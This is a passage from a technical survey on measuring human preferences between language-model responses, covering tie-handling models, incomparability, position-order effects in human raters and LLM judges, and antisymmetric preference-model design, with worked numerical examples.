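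**Forcing a choice** means removing the tie button. Saravanan and colleagues model the undecided raters as tossing a fair coin, which gives (1 + μ)/2 = 0.55. They chose this assumption because it is the most favourable to forced choice, and they prove that even under it, the results can't show how many raters were undecided. Real raters may not toss fair coins. If all seventy undecided raters pick the longer response, the result is 0.90 or 0.20, depending on which response is longer. Ghafouri and colleagues go further and argue that many answers in preference datasets don't express a genuine preference. They criticise researchers for refining methods for combining these answers without first asking whether the answers are preferences.

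**Counting a tie as half** a vote for each response also gives 0.55. It always restores antisymmetry, because the two halves put the missing α back. Munos and colleagues use this rule in an appendix, where each person gives every response a score and the comparison counts as

(sign(u − v) + 1)/2,

which is 1 if the score u of the first response is higher, 0 if it is lower, and 1/2 if the scores are equal. A response then gets exactly 1/2 against itself without any special convention. A neighbouring example in the same appendix counts u ≥ v as a full win. No ties can occur between the three policies in that example, so its results are correct, but the rule would give each policy a probability of 2/3 of beating itself.

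Counting each tie as half a vote gives the same average as having undecided raters toss fair coins, but with much less noise. With 100 raters from the 20–10–70 population, the standard error is about 0.027 with half-votes and 0.050 with coin tosses. Forcing a choice would therefore take about 3.4 times as many raters to reach the same precision, so a developer who intends to treat undecided raters as evenly split should let them say they are undecided.

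Public leaderboards commonly use half-votes. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports that Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, did so. *CoArena* (2026) describes a similar system for comparing AI agents, which also lets raters answer "both unacceptable". The system stores that answer separately because it gives information about quality, but scores it as a tie because it favours neither agent. This is reasonable for ranking, but a developer who kept only the scores couldn't tell two excellent responses from two useless ones.

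**Dropping ties** leaves 20 votes against 10, or 0.67. This is the chance that a random person prefers y *given that they have a preference*, which differs from the quantity in the definition. A pair that split 2 to 1 with 97 ties would also get 0.67. The people who remain change from pair to pair, so the population is no longer a fixed ν. Only about 30 of every 100 answers remain, which raises the standard error to about 0.09.

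*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) mentions one more repair, which it calls "add", where a tie counts as a full win for both sides. In the example, y gets 90 wins and y' gets 80. As shares of the raters, these add up to 1.7, so they need rescaling. Dividing y's 90 wins by the total of 170 gives 0.53.

All of these repairs except forcing a choice put the same response ahead, but the size of its lead differs, and that can change which response looks best. Suppose a second candidate splits raters 60–40 against the same rival y', with no ties. If ties count as half, the second candidate has the better record (0.60 against 0.55). If the developer drops ties, the first does better (0.67 against 0.60). The choice also affects training, because a Bradley-Terry reward model needs a score difference of 0.20 to match 0.55 but 0.69 to match 0.67, more than three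 times as much.

It is better to record all three shares, because a reader can compute 0.55 or 0.67 from "20, 10 and 70" but can't recover the shares from either number.

### Giving ties their own probability

Statisticians have had models for a third answer since the 1960s. W. A. Glenn and H. A. David extended Thurstone's model in 1960, P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper extended Bradley-Terry in 1967, and Roger Davidson extended Bradley-Terry in a different way in 1970. Agresti (1992) notes that all three papers illustrated their models with data from the same 1958 experiment, in which 30 secretaries were the judges.

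Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain the reasoning behind the two Bradley-Terry versions. Rao and Kupper thought that some judges can't detect small differences, and that a judge declares a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold. Let π = exp(r) be the worth of y, π' the worth of y', and κ ≥ 1 a number that grows with the threshold. Then

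P(y wins) = π / (π + κπ') = σ(r − r' − log κ),
P(tie) = (κ² − 1)ππ' / [(π + κπ')(π' + κπ)].

With κ = 1 the threshold is zero, so there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. In the inflation example, the shares 0.20, 0.10 and 0.70 correspond to κ = 6 and π/π' = 1.5. With the same scores but no threshold, raters would choose y with probability 1.5/2.5 = 0.60. The model in effect assumes that the undecided raters lean slightly towards y and would choose accordingly if they could detect smaller differences.

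Davidson started from Luce's Choice Axiom and therefore wanted the ratio of wins to losses to be π/π', which isn't so in the Rao-Kupper model. He also wanted the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. The result is

P(y wins) = π / (π + π' + δ√(ππ')),
P(tie) = δ√(ππ') / (π + π' + δ√(ππ')),

where δ ≥ 0 sets how common ties are. The example gives π/π' = 2 and δ ≈ 4.95. Since the worths are in the ratio 2 to 1, removing ties from the model leaves 0.67, the same answer as dropping them from the data. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains why. Davidson's model splits into two steps, first whether the rater has a preference and then which way it goes, and the second step is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The Rao-Kupper model doesn't split in this way, because a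 single threshold affects both steps. Davidson's version also extends to choices among more than two items, as *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) shows, which would suit surveys that offer four responses at once.

We can't tell from one pair which model is right, because each model has two free parameters and fits any three shares exactly. Testing them takes data on many responses, with one κ or δ for all of them. The results so far are mixed. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* found that Davidson's model fitted clearly worse than the simple repairs, which the paper describes as unexpected. But it compared machine learning algorithms, and a tie meant that their results were too close to matter in practice, so the finding tells us little about people reading chatbot answers.

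Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts compare Chinese paintings, with "tie" as one of the answers. They converted the 45,900 judgments into scores, once with the Elo system from chess and once with Davidson's model. When they anchored both sets of scores to the same expert ratings, the two methods gave the same winner for 98.5% of pairs. Without those ratings, the average gap between the two sets of scores rose from 0.157 to 0.282 on a five-point scale. The treatment of ties may matter little if one only needs an order, but a preference probability also depends on the sizes of the differences between scores, which did change.

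Ties are still commonly discarded in training. Chen and colleagues cite the developers of Llama 3, who removed pairs of similar responses before applying direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. When Chen and colleagues added near-tied pairs to ordinary DPO for translation and summarisation, the models performed worse, which supports the developers' choice. When they replaced the Bradley-Terry formula inside DPO with either of the tie models, they could add the same pairs without this drop in performance. However, their ties came from automatic scores. In translation, for example, they treated the two outputs with the closest quality scores as a tie. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether ties declared by people carry the same information.

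### How often people call it a tie

Ties are common enough for the choice of repair to matter. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, examined three sets of votes from LMArena, covering 106,000 comparisons of text models, 24,000 of models that search the web, and 30,000 of models that interpret images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were ties. If 35% of votes are ties and the rest split two to one, counting each tie as half a vote for each response gives the more popular response a preference probability of 0.61, while dropping ties gives 0.67.

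*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) reports lower tie rates for 13,952 human comparisons of arguments, collected for a 2020 dataset. People declared a tie in 14.4% of comparisons of the arguments' logic, 17.6% for rhetoric and 15.6% for dialectic. When language models judged the arguments instead, the rate depended heavily on the model and the prompt, and one small model called a tie in 92% of cases, so a tie rate measured with an LLM judge is a poor substitute for one measured with people.

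Both tie models assume that ties become more likely as the two scores get closer. Tang and colleagues tested a version of this assumption by skipping the update that normally moves two models' ratings towards each other after a draw. Predictions of later votes became 1–3% more accurate in relative terms, even though they covered draws too. Skipping the same number of updates at random made no difference. The gap between two models' ratings was almost no help in predicting whether a vote would be a draw, and the prompt was a better predictor. In a sample of 3,000 votes, with GPT-4.1 grading the prompts, draws were 1.37 times as likely for the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely for the most objective ones.

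This is good evidence against reading a draw as a sign that two *models* are equally able, but it doesn't show that the two *responses* were unequal. If someone asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will both say Paris, and a tie is the right verdict on that pair. So a single δ or κ for all prompts is probably too crude for estimating P(y ≻ y' | x), which concerns two particular responses. A tie parameter that varies with the prompt would fit these data better.

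### Equally good, or impossible to compare

A rater who declines to choose may think the two responses are equally good, or may be unable to compare them, for example when one response to a grieving user is warm and the other is full of practical advice. Counting a tie as half a win for each response treats both cases the same way.

Decision theory usually rules out the second. Its completeness axiom requires a person either to prefer one of any two options or to be indifferent between them. Lederman (2023) quotes the economist Robert Aumann calling completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms of utility theory. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a theory without it. If a person prefers a to b, a still gets a higher utility, but a higher utility no longer implies a preference. Reward models make it easy to mistake a higher score for a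 preference, because they score every response and one nearly always scores higher, even when people would refuse to rank the two.

Philosophers separate indifference from incomparability with the small-improvement argument. *Incommensurable Values*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates it with a case from Joseph Raz. Someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one. It doesn't seem better, so the original two careers are not equally good.

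We can test this argument by correcting a small typing error in y, in the pair that split 20–10–70, and collecting another round of ratings. If the seventy undecided people were indifferent, and they notice the correction and care about it even slightly, all of them should now prefer y. The split would become 90–10–0, and the preference probability, with ties counted as half, would rise from 0.55 to 0.90. If they couldn't compare the two responses, they will probably still be undecided, and the probability would stay at 0.55.

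A result of 55% wouldn't quite settle the matter, because limited perception can produce the same pattern. Benavoli and Azzimonti discuss raters with a limit of discernibility, who notice a difference only if it is large enough. Suppose a rater notices only differences above 1, and the original y is worth 0, y' is worth 0.7 and the corrected y is worth 1.2. The rater sees that the correction improved y but can't separate y' from either version, because the gaps are 0.7 and 0.5. This rater behaves like Raz's undecided graduate despite having a complete ranking.

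We can tell the two apart by improving the response a second time. If the rater notices this improvement too, the new version is worth more than 2.2, so it beats y' by more than 1.5, and a rater whose only problem is a threshold must now prefer it. A rater who notices both improvements and is still undecided has a problem other than a threshold.

Philosophers still disagree about what that problem is. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that besides better, worse and equally good there is a fourth relation, "on a par", and that two options on a par are comparable. Applied to responses, her chaining argument starts with a terrible version of y, which is clearly worse than y', and improves it in small steps, each in a single respect, until it becomes y. If no such step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, y must still be comparable with y'. *Parity and Comparability*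 objects that this premise about small steps nearly assumes the conclusion, since it leaves very little room for any incomparability. *The small improvement argument* (2008) offers a more deflationary reading, on which "better than" is vague and there may be no definite answer for some pairs, just as there is none about whether some people are tall.

Someone estimating a preference probability doesn't need to decide between parity, incomparability and vagueness, because the three shares are the same on all of them. But the difference between these views and plain indifference matters, because a minor advantage, such as a lower cost, can decide between two responses when users are indifferent but not when they can't compare them. If they can't compare them, it is often better for the developer to have the user asked what kind of answer they want.

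### What a forced choice still predicts

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that people forced to choose between responses they can't compare will look irrational to a system that learns from their choices. Asked the same question at different times, they may pick at random and so reverse themselves, and the system will treat the reversal as error. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) concludes that learning from preferences is reliable only if there is always a preference to learn. For example, if a tourist can't compare Lisbon and Barcelona but has to pick one, picking Lisbon doesn't show that Lisbon is better for them.

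The natural reply is that the tourist still went to Lisbon. If 55 out of 100 people pick y when they must pick something, then 0.55 describes what people do and predicts how likely the next person is to pick y under the same conditions, whatever thinking, if any, is behind the choice. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* grants that, with enough good data, developers could in principle train AI systems to reproduce human responses to hard choices.

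The reply works for forecasts, within limits. A forced choice predicts other forced choices with a similar layout, since undecided people may follow small cues in the layout. It is less good at predicting what chatbot users will do, because they mostly see one answer and can close the window if they dislike it. The reply also doesn't justify treating 0.55 as a measure of how much people want y. A model that always gives y goes against the preferences of 10 people in 100 if the number comes from the 20–10–70 population, but 45 in 100 if it comes from a population in which everyone has a firm view.

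## Measuring and correcting the effect of presentation order

An order effect occurs when the choice changes because of which response comes first. This breaks one of the conditions for antisymmetry. A swap test measures the effect by showing the same pair in both orders.

Let f(y, y') be the average of f_z(y, y') over the rater population, which is the chance that a random rater picks y when it comes first. Under forced choice and without an order effect,

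f(y, y') + f(y', y) = 1.

Each term is the probability of picking the response shown first, so a sum above 1 means that being shown first helps a response, and a sum below 1 means that being shown second helps.

Suppose 100 people see a short explanation of inflation followed by a long one, and 70 pick the short one. Another 100 people see the long one first, and 50 of them pick the long one. The sum is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, so the test has found an order effect. The short explanation wins 70% of the time when it comes first but only 50% when it comes second. Symmetrising means averaging these two figures:

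(0.7 + 1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.6.

The same calculation gives 0.4 for the long explanation, and the two symmetrised values always add to 1. In this example, placing either response first raises its share to 0.1 above its symmetrised value, and placing it second lowers its share to 0.1 below that value.

With 100 people in each order, the standard error of the sum is about 0.07, so 1.2 is clearly above 1. With ten people in each order, it is 0.21, which is too large to distinguish 1.2 from 1. Most preference datasets have only a few raters per pair, so researchers usually pool many pairs and measure how often the first response wins overall. Pooling works only if the order is randomised. Even then, opposite order effects can cancel out, for example if raters favour the first of two short responses and the second of two long ones.

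Randomising the order has almost no effect on precision. The symmetrised estimate from these 200 people has a standard error of 0.034, almost the same as if all 200 had ignored the order. A developer who only wants the symmetrised value can therefore show each rater the pair once, in a random order.

### How many flips random choice can produce

Showing both orders to the same judge also lets us see whether the verdict flips, meaning that the judge picks the same position both times and therefore a different response. But judges who ignore the order also produce flips when they are inconsistent.

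Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, work out how many flips inconsistency can explain. Suppose a judge picks its favoured response with probability p each time, independently and regardless of order. The verdict flips if the judge picks the favoured response in one order and the other response in the other order. The probability is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

The flip rate expected from random choice, 2p(1 − p), is 0.18 at p = 0.9 and 0.42 at p = 0.7. It peaks at 0.5 when p = 0.5, where the judge is equally likely to pick either response. The average over pairs with different values of p can't exceed 0.5 either, so a flip rate above 50% must come from something other than random choice.

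A judge who follows position can exceed 50%. If the judge ignores the content and picks the first response with probability q, the verdict flips whenever it picks the same position twice, which has probability

q² + (1 − q)².

This is 0.5 at q = 0.5 and rises to 1 for a judge who always picks the first response, or always the second.

Most judges presumably pay some attention to both content and position. Let s be the symmetrised probability for one judge and pair, and let d be the amount that coming first adds to it. If the judge's two answers are independent, the chance of a flip is

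2s(1 − s) + 2d².

A single judge with the probabilities in the inflation example has s = 0.6 and d = 0.1, so the flip rate is 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50. Order changes the short explanation's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, but it adds only two points to the flip rate. A flip rate below 50% is therefore little evidence for or against an order effect.

The direction of the flips is more informative. In the example, the judge picks the response shown first both times with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the response shown second both times with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The difference is 0.20, the amount by which 0.7 + 0.5 exceeds 1. This equality always holds under forced choice, even if the judge's two answers are not independent. Without an order effect, an inconsistent judge flips in both directions equally often.

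### Order effects in people

Evidence on how presentation order affects people's preferences is limited, and much of it comes from data collected for other purposes. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Response 2 won 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 won 36.5%, while ratings in the remaining tasks averaged out to no preference. Response 2 therefore won about 53% of the pairs with a winner. There were more than 7,000 such pairs, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

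Wang and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Raters may have favoured the response they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The raters also gave each response its own helpfulness score, and Response 2 scored higher in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%, as we would expect if the second responses were better. But raters saw both responses when they scored them, so favouring the one they read last could have affected these scores too. Separating the two explanations would require assigning the positions at random.

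Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, report a gap in the opposite direction. Their benchmark contains 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, which people compared on five criteria. Excluding ties, people preferred response A in 58% to 64% of judgments on every criterion except safety. They may have favored the first response because of its position, or better models may have supplied response A more often.

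de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, did randomise the positions. They recruited 300 native English speakers through Prolific to compare 1,000 pairs of responses, with three people per pair, and placed each response on the left or right at random. The interface blurred all the text except the part under the mouse cursor, so the researchers could track what people read. They found no bias towards either position (χ² = 0.29, p = 0.593).

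This study had about 2,900 usable choices. If the test compared them with an even split, its non-significant result corresponds to roughly 50.5% for one position, give or take two points. A gap as large as the one in HelpSteer2-Preference would probably have shown up. However, the unusual interface may have made people read more carefully than normal. In about half of the trials, they went back to a part they had already read, most often the response they later chose. The test could also have missed biases that differ from person to person and cancel out.

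Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, ran a swap test on individuals. They recruited 75 experienced workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform, and divided them into 25 groups of three. Each group judged 15 pairs of answers to one question, and also judged the same pairs with the two answers in reverse order. Workers were told to open answer A before answer B, and they had to choose one.

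For each worker, the researchers counted how often the same position won in both orders, meaning that the worker's preference flipped when the responses were swapped. The average was 20% for whichever position won more often in this way, compared with 24% to 25% for each position under random choice. They give no figure for the other position, so the total flip rate could be anywhere from 20% to 40%. If it was near 40%, flips in the two directions nearly balanced, and inconsistency alone could explain them. If it was near 20%, almost all flips favoured one position, and there was a real order effect of up to 20 points.

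Memory makes this kind of test hard to interpret. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FiRE*, decided against a swap test on their human raters because people may remember a pair, or their earlier judgment of it, when they see it again in the opposite order. Koo and colleagues' workers saw each pair twice within 30 questions. Any who remembered their first answer and repeated it would have looked more consistent than they were.

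Randomly assigning each person to one of the two orders avoids this problem, because nobody sees a pair twice. This measures the average order effect in the population, but it can't identify which people would change their preference if the order changed. Showing the same people both orders, with a long delay in between, would help identify them, although their opinions may also change in the meantime. The studies suggest that order effects in people are modest on average, at least when raters can reread both responses.

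### Order effects in LLM judges

An LLM judge is a language model that compares responses in place of a human rater. Swap tests are easy to run on an LLM judge because it has no memory of earlier comparisons unless the developer includes them in the prompt. These tests often show much larger order effects than the human studies do.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Judges tend to favour longer summaries, so the researchers had the models revise theirs until nearly all were close to a tenth of the article's length. Four LLM judges then each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders, with no option of a tie. The researchers ran the whole test twice, once with the article before the summaries in the prompt and once with it after.

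The last column below is the average of f(y, y') + f(y', y) over all pairs, calculated from the two kinds of flip.

| Judge | Position of article | First summary won both times | Second summary won both times | All flips | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | before | 52.3% | 1.0% | 53.2% | 1.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | after | 7.2% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | before | 10.7% | 17.3% | 28.0% | 0.93 |
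| GPT-4o-mini | after | 10.2% | 35.8% | 45.9% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5-mini | before | 15.4% | 11.7% | 27.1% | 1.04 |
| GPT-5-mini | after | 8.4% | 40.2% | 48.6% | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | before | 19.3% | 5.9% | 25.2% | 1.13 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | after | 11.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% | 0.99 |

The flip rate ranges from 24% to 53%, and only one figure is above the 50% that random choice could produce. The sums show strong order effects even where the flip rate is well below 50%. When the article comes last, GPT-5-mini flips on 48.6% of pairs, which is close to the rate for random choice, but more than four in five of those flips favour the second summary.

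GPT-OSS-120b has a sum of 0.99 in the same layout but flips on almost a quarter of pairs. Either it is inconsistent for reasons unrelated to order, or it favours the first summary on some pairs and the second on others. An average over many pairs can't distinguish these two explanations.

The direction of the order effect depends on the prompt as well as the judge. DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly favours the first summary when the article comes before the summaries, and favours the second when the article comes after them. In seven of the eight rows, the judge favours the summary next to the article. Subtracting a judge's order effect measured with one prompt from results obtained with another would therefore be a mistake.

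Pairs of summaries with flips were barely more similar in meaning than pairs without them (0.876 against 0.868 on a measure with a maximum of 1), so developers can't avoid order effects just by removing near-duplicates. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't see much difference in quality. We might then expect flips mainly on pairs of very similar summaries, but the small gap doesn't refute their explanation, because two summaries can be similar in wording and still differ in quality, or the reverse.

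Awuni and colleagues found even more flips. Judges from four families of open models each compared responses to 194 prompts in both orders, and 55.4% of all verdicts flipped. The rate was 78.8% for Gemma 2, 53.4% for Yi 1.5, 47.3% for Llama 3.1 and 42.1% for Qwen 2.5. A judge that ignored the content and picked the first response 88% of the time would flip its verdicts at about Gemma's rate. The rates for Llama and Qwen could come from inconsistency, a milder order effect or both.

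These models are fairly old, and stronger judges tend to do better. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve judges on their benchmark with ties allowed. On average, the judges kept 64.8% of their verdicts after a swap, ranging from 31.1% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, to 87.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. A judge can favor neither position overall and still change many of its verdicts after a swap. Qwen3-32B chose the first and second positions almost equally often but kept only 68.1% of its verdicts.

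Allowing ties doesn't reliably make verdicts consistent across the two orders. When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option, the share of pairs with conflicting verdicts rose in six of the eight settings. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, the share of pairs where the winner changed with the order fell from 27.1% to 12.8%, but another 26.4% had a tie in one order and a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used the option, but its share of changed winners in the same layout rose from 53.2% to 69.8%, so mentioning the option was enough to change its verdicts.

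When the judges compared the summaries on one criterion at a time, conflicts fell by 44% to 65% across the eight settings if they also wrote an analysis before each verdict and could declare a tie. Much of this stability came from ties in both orders, which made up 51% to 67% of the results. The same summary won in both orders only 9% to 29% of the time. The ties might accurately reflect closely matched summaries, but we can't tell without human judgments.

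### Why training needs antisymmetry

Order also matters when developers train a preference model, even if the raters were unaffected by it. Let m(a, b) be the model's output when a is the first input and b the second, read as the probability that a wins. Preference data usually record the winner and then the loser, so a natural training objective is to minimise

L = −E[log m(winner, loser)],

where E is the average over the recorded comparisons. If 70% of people prefer y to y' and 30% prefer y', the loss for this pair is

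L = −0.7 log m(y, y') − 0.3 log m(y', y).

This formula doesn't link m(y, y') to m(y', y), so the model can output 1 for both. Because the winner is always the first input, a model that always outputs 1 brings the loss to 0, its lowest possible value. This model has learned how the developer stored the data and nothing about what people prefer. It will score 100% on new pairs stored in the same way, and 50% if someone shuffles the order within each pair.

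Antisymmetry rules this out. If m(y, y') = q, then m(y', y) must be 1 − q. For a pair in which a share p of people prefer y, the loss becomes

L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

This is the cross-entropy score of Munos and colleagues with its sign reversed. Its derivative, −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p, so the loss is lowest when q equals the true preference probability. At p = 0.7 the lowest possible loss is 0.61 rather than 0. A training loss close to zero on data where people are known to disagree is therefore a warning sign, although memorising the training data can also produce it.

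### Making a preference model antisymmetric

Developers can avoid the constant solution without building antisymmetry into the model, for example by randomising the order of the inputs and giving the model a label for which one won. The first input then wins half the time, so always outputting 1 becomes a very bad strategy.

The probabilities a model learns depend on whether the random input order matches the order the rater saw. In the inflation example, a model that receives the responses in the rater's order will learn 0.7 and 0.5, which include the order effect. If the developer reshuffles the responses before training, the model will learn the symmetrised values of 0.6 and 0.4, as long as equal numbers of raters saw each order.

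Developers can also **train on both orders** by adding a copy of every comparison with the responses swapped and the label reversed. Wang and colleagues did this for a model that writes an explanation before naming the better response. The model scored 88.1 on RewardBench, a test of how well models pick the better of two responses, compared with 86.8 when trained without the swapped copies.

With unlimited data, both methods give the right probabilities for pairs like those in the training set. But Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2022) point out in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* that neither method guarantees antisymmetry on new pairs. Gao and colleagues tested three versions of MT-Ranker, a model trained specifically to pick the better of two translations. The largest version gave the same verdict in both orders only 62.7% of the time, and swapping the translations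 lowered its agreement with human raters from 61.6% to 41.9%.

**Averaging the outputs** does guarantee antisymmetry. The developer runs the model in both orders and uses

[m(y, y') + 1 − m(y', y)]/2,

which is the same calculation as symmetrising the human data. It works with any model, including an LLM judge, but it doubles the cost of each comparison. Chau and colleagues regard the combination of swapped copies and averaging as an ad hoc solution with doubtful theoretical support.

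The alternative is a model that can't violate antisymmetry in the first place. Chau and colleagues write the probability as σ(g(y, y')), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. Since σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1, the two probabilities add up to 1 exactly when

g(y, y') = −g(y', y).

A function is skew-symmetric if it changes sign when the two responses are swapped. The simplest example is a difference between two scores, r(y) − r(y'). Ordinary reward models use this form, so developers who train them don't have to worry about the constant solution. The drawback is that the scores put all responses in a single ranking.

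**Skew-symmetric embeddings** keep the guarantee without requiring a ranking. The model represents each response by a list of numbers. With two numbers per response, (a, b) for y and (a', b') for y', it calculates

g(y, y') = a · b' − b · a'.

Swapping the responses turns this into a' · b − b' · a, which is the same number with the opposite sign. For two identical responses, g is 0 and the probability is 1/2, as antisymmetry requires. If y is (2, 1) and y' is (1, 1), then g = 2 − 1 = 1 and the probability is 0.73. In the other order, g = −1 and the probability is 0.27.

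If the second number is 1 for every response, g reduces to a − a', the difference between two scores. Varying the second number lets the model represent more patterns, including cycles. With longer lists, the model adds up several terms of the same form, each of which changes sign when the responses swap places.

Chau and colleagues use the same idea in a Gaussian process, a statistical method that learns a function by assuming that similar inputs have similar outputs. The method needs a measure k of the similarity between two items, and they turn it into a measure of the similarity between two *pairs*, (u, u') and (v, v'):

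k(u, v) · k(u', v') − k(u, v') · k(u', v).

The first product is large if the pairs match in the order given, and the second is large if they match with one pair reversed. Their difference changes sign whenever either pair is reversed. With a suitable k, this method can provably approximate any continuous skew-symmetric function that approaches zero for extreme inputs. It can therefore fit almost any set of antisymmetric preference probabilities, whereas a difference between scores can't.

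None of these designs corrects biased data. If a developer's strongest model always supplies the second response and raters favour whatever comes second, a skew-symmetric model will learn the whole advantage as a preference for the stronger model's writing. Its probabilities will then be wrong, even though they add up to 1 across the two orders.

An **explicit order term** addresses the raters' order effect directly. Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver added one to the Bradley-Terry model in 1977. In a simple version, coming first multiplies a response's worth by a number γ:

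P(y wins when shown first) = γπ / (γπ + π'),
P(y wins when shown second) = π / (π + γπ').

In the inflation example, the probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 give γ ≈ 1.53 and π/π' ≈ 1.53. To remove the order effect from the prediction, the developer sets γ to 1, which gives 1.53/2.53 ≈ 0.60. Estimating γ requires a record of the order that each rater saw, and enough variation in that order to separate γ from the quality of the responses. It also assumes that the order effect is equally strong for all pairs that share a γ, which the results on LLM judges make doubtful when prompts differ in layout.

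### What symmetrising hides

A symmetrised probability of 1/2 can come from very different raters. A judge who always picks the first response chooses y with probability 1 in one order and 0 in the other, which averages to 1/2. A population in which half the people firmly prefer y and half firmly prefer y' gives 1/2 in each order, so the average is the same. Only the population's result shows that people are evenly divided, because the judge's choices depend on order alone and give no information about the responses. A developer could reasonably offer users both responses when people are divided, but should replace a judge who always picks the first.

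Symmetrising also understates preferences when a judge follows position only some of the time. Suppose a judge picks the first response without reading with probability w, and otherwise picks y with probability p. The chance of choosing y is w + (1 − w)p when y comes first and (1 − w)p when it comes second. The symmetrised value is therefore

s = w/2 + (1 − w)p, so s − 1/2 = (1 − w)(p − 1/2).

Symmetrising removes the bias towards the first position but leaves the result too close to 1/2. With w = 0.5 and p = 0.9, y wins 95% of the time when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. The symmetrised probability is 0.70, although the judge prefers y 90% of the time when it reads the responses. We can recover p under this model because w equals f(y, y') + f(y', y) − 1, which is 0.5 here. The Davidson-Beaver model fits the same 95% and 45% exactly, but it estimates the probability of preferring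 y as 0.80.

We can't determine from the data for a single pair which of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 is right, because each follows from a different assumption about how order affects the judge. In the inflation example, where the order effect is smaller, the three methods give 0.600, 0.604 and 0.625. Symmetrising is therefore a good correction when the order effect is weak, but when it is strong, it is better to change the judge or the prompt than to rely on a formula.

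Awuni and colleagues ran into this problem when they measured how much more support judges give to responses from their own family of models. They scored every flipped pair as half a win for each side, so those pairs added nothing to the measured difference. The extra support was 6.7 percentage points over all pairs and 21.1 points among pairs that didn't flip. They caution against treating 21.1 as the corrected figure, because the pairs that don't flip are a different sample, drawn disproportionately from the more stable judges.

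Agreement with human raters also depends on when developers combine the two orders. Gao and colleagues have an LLM judge compare two translations on faithfulness, fluency and style, then derive an overall verdict from the three answers. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, combining the two orders separately for each criterion gave 65.9% agreement with human raters, compared with 54.1% for reaching an overall verdict in each order and combining those. The likely reason is that two conflicting overall verdicts cancel out into a tie, which is always wrong on this test because people had chosen a winner for every pair. Combining earlier preserves the judgments on any criteria where the judge was consistent across the two orders.

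The simplest protection is to publish the result for each order alongside the average. Anyone who sees "0.95 when first, 0.45 when second" can calculate the average of 0.70 and see that they should put little trust in it.

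## Telling inconsistent raters from raters who disagree

A preference probability of 0.70 can come from raters who waver, raters who firmly disagree with each other or, under forced choice, raters who have no view. Researchers can distinguish these cases by asking some raters the same question twice and letting others decline to answer, but not by collecting more labels of the usual kind.

### Three numbers behind one probability

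Saravanan and colleagues code a choice of y as +1, a choice of y' as −1, and a non-answer (such as a tie or an abstention) as 0. Let m(z) be the average answer rater z would give if asked about the pair many times, and let a(z) be the share of those times that z would give a non-answer. Then the lead μ of y over y', introduced in the discussion of ties, is the average of m(Z) across raters, and the share α of non-answers is the average of a(Z). The model adds τ, the variance of m(Z) across raters, to measure persistent disagreement.

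In this model, undecided raters toss a fair coin when they have to choose. These tosses don't change μ, so μ = 2P − 1, where P stands for P(y ≻ y' | x). For example, if P = 0.7, then μ = 0.4.

τ is not the variance of the labels, which is 1 − μ² under forced choice whatever the raters are like. It is 0 if all raters have the same average answer, and reaches its maximum of 1 if half of them always pick y and the other half always pick y'.

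The table shows three populations with P = 0.7.

| Population | τ | α | Two different raters disagree | One rater gives two different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavering: everyone picks y 70% of the time | 0 | 0 | 42% | 42% |
| Split: 70% always pick y and 30% never do | 0.84 | 0 | 42% | 0% |
| Undecided: 40% firmly prefer y and 60% toss a coin | 0.24 | 0.6 | 42% | 30% |

Two different raters disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 in every row. In the undecided population, only the coin-tossers change their answers, and they do so half the time, so a random rater changes their answer with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The coin-tossers have m = 0 and everyone else has m = 1, so τ = 0.4 − 0.4² = 0.24.

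### What forced choices leave open

Most preference datasets contain one forced choice per rater and pair, with nothing to link the answers of the same person. Saravanan and colleagues prove that such data determine μ and nothing else. Every combination of α and τ that satisfies

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

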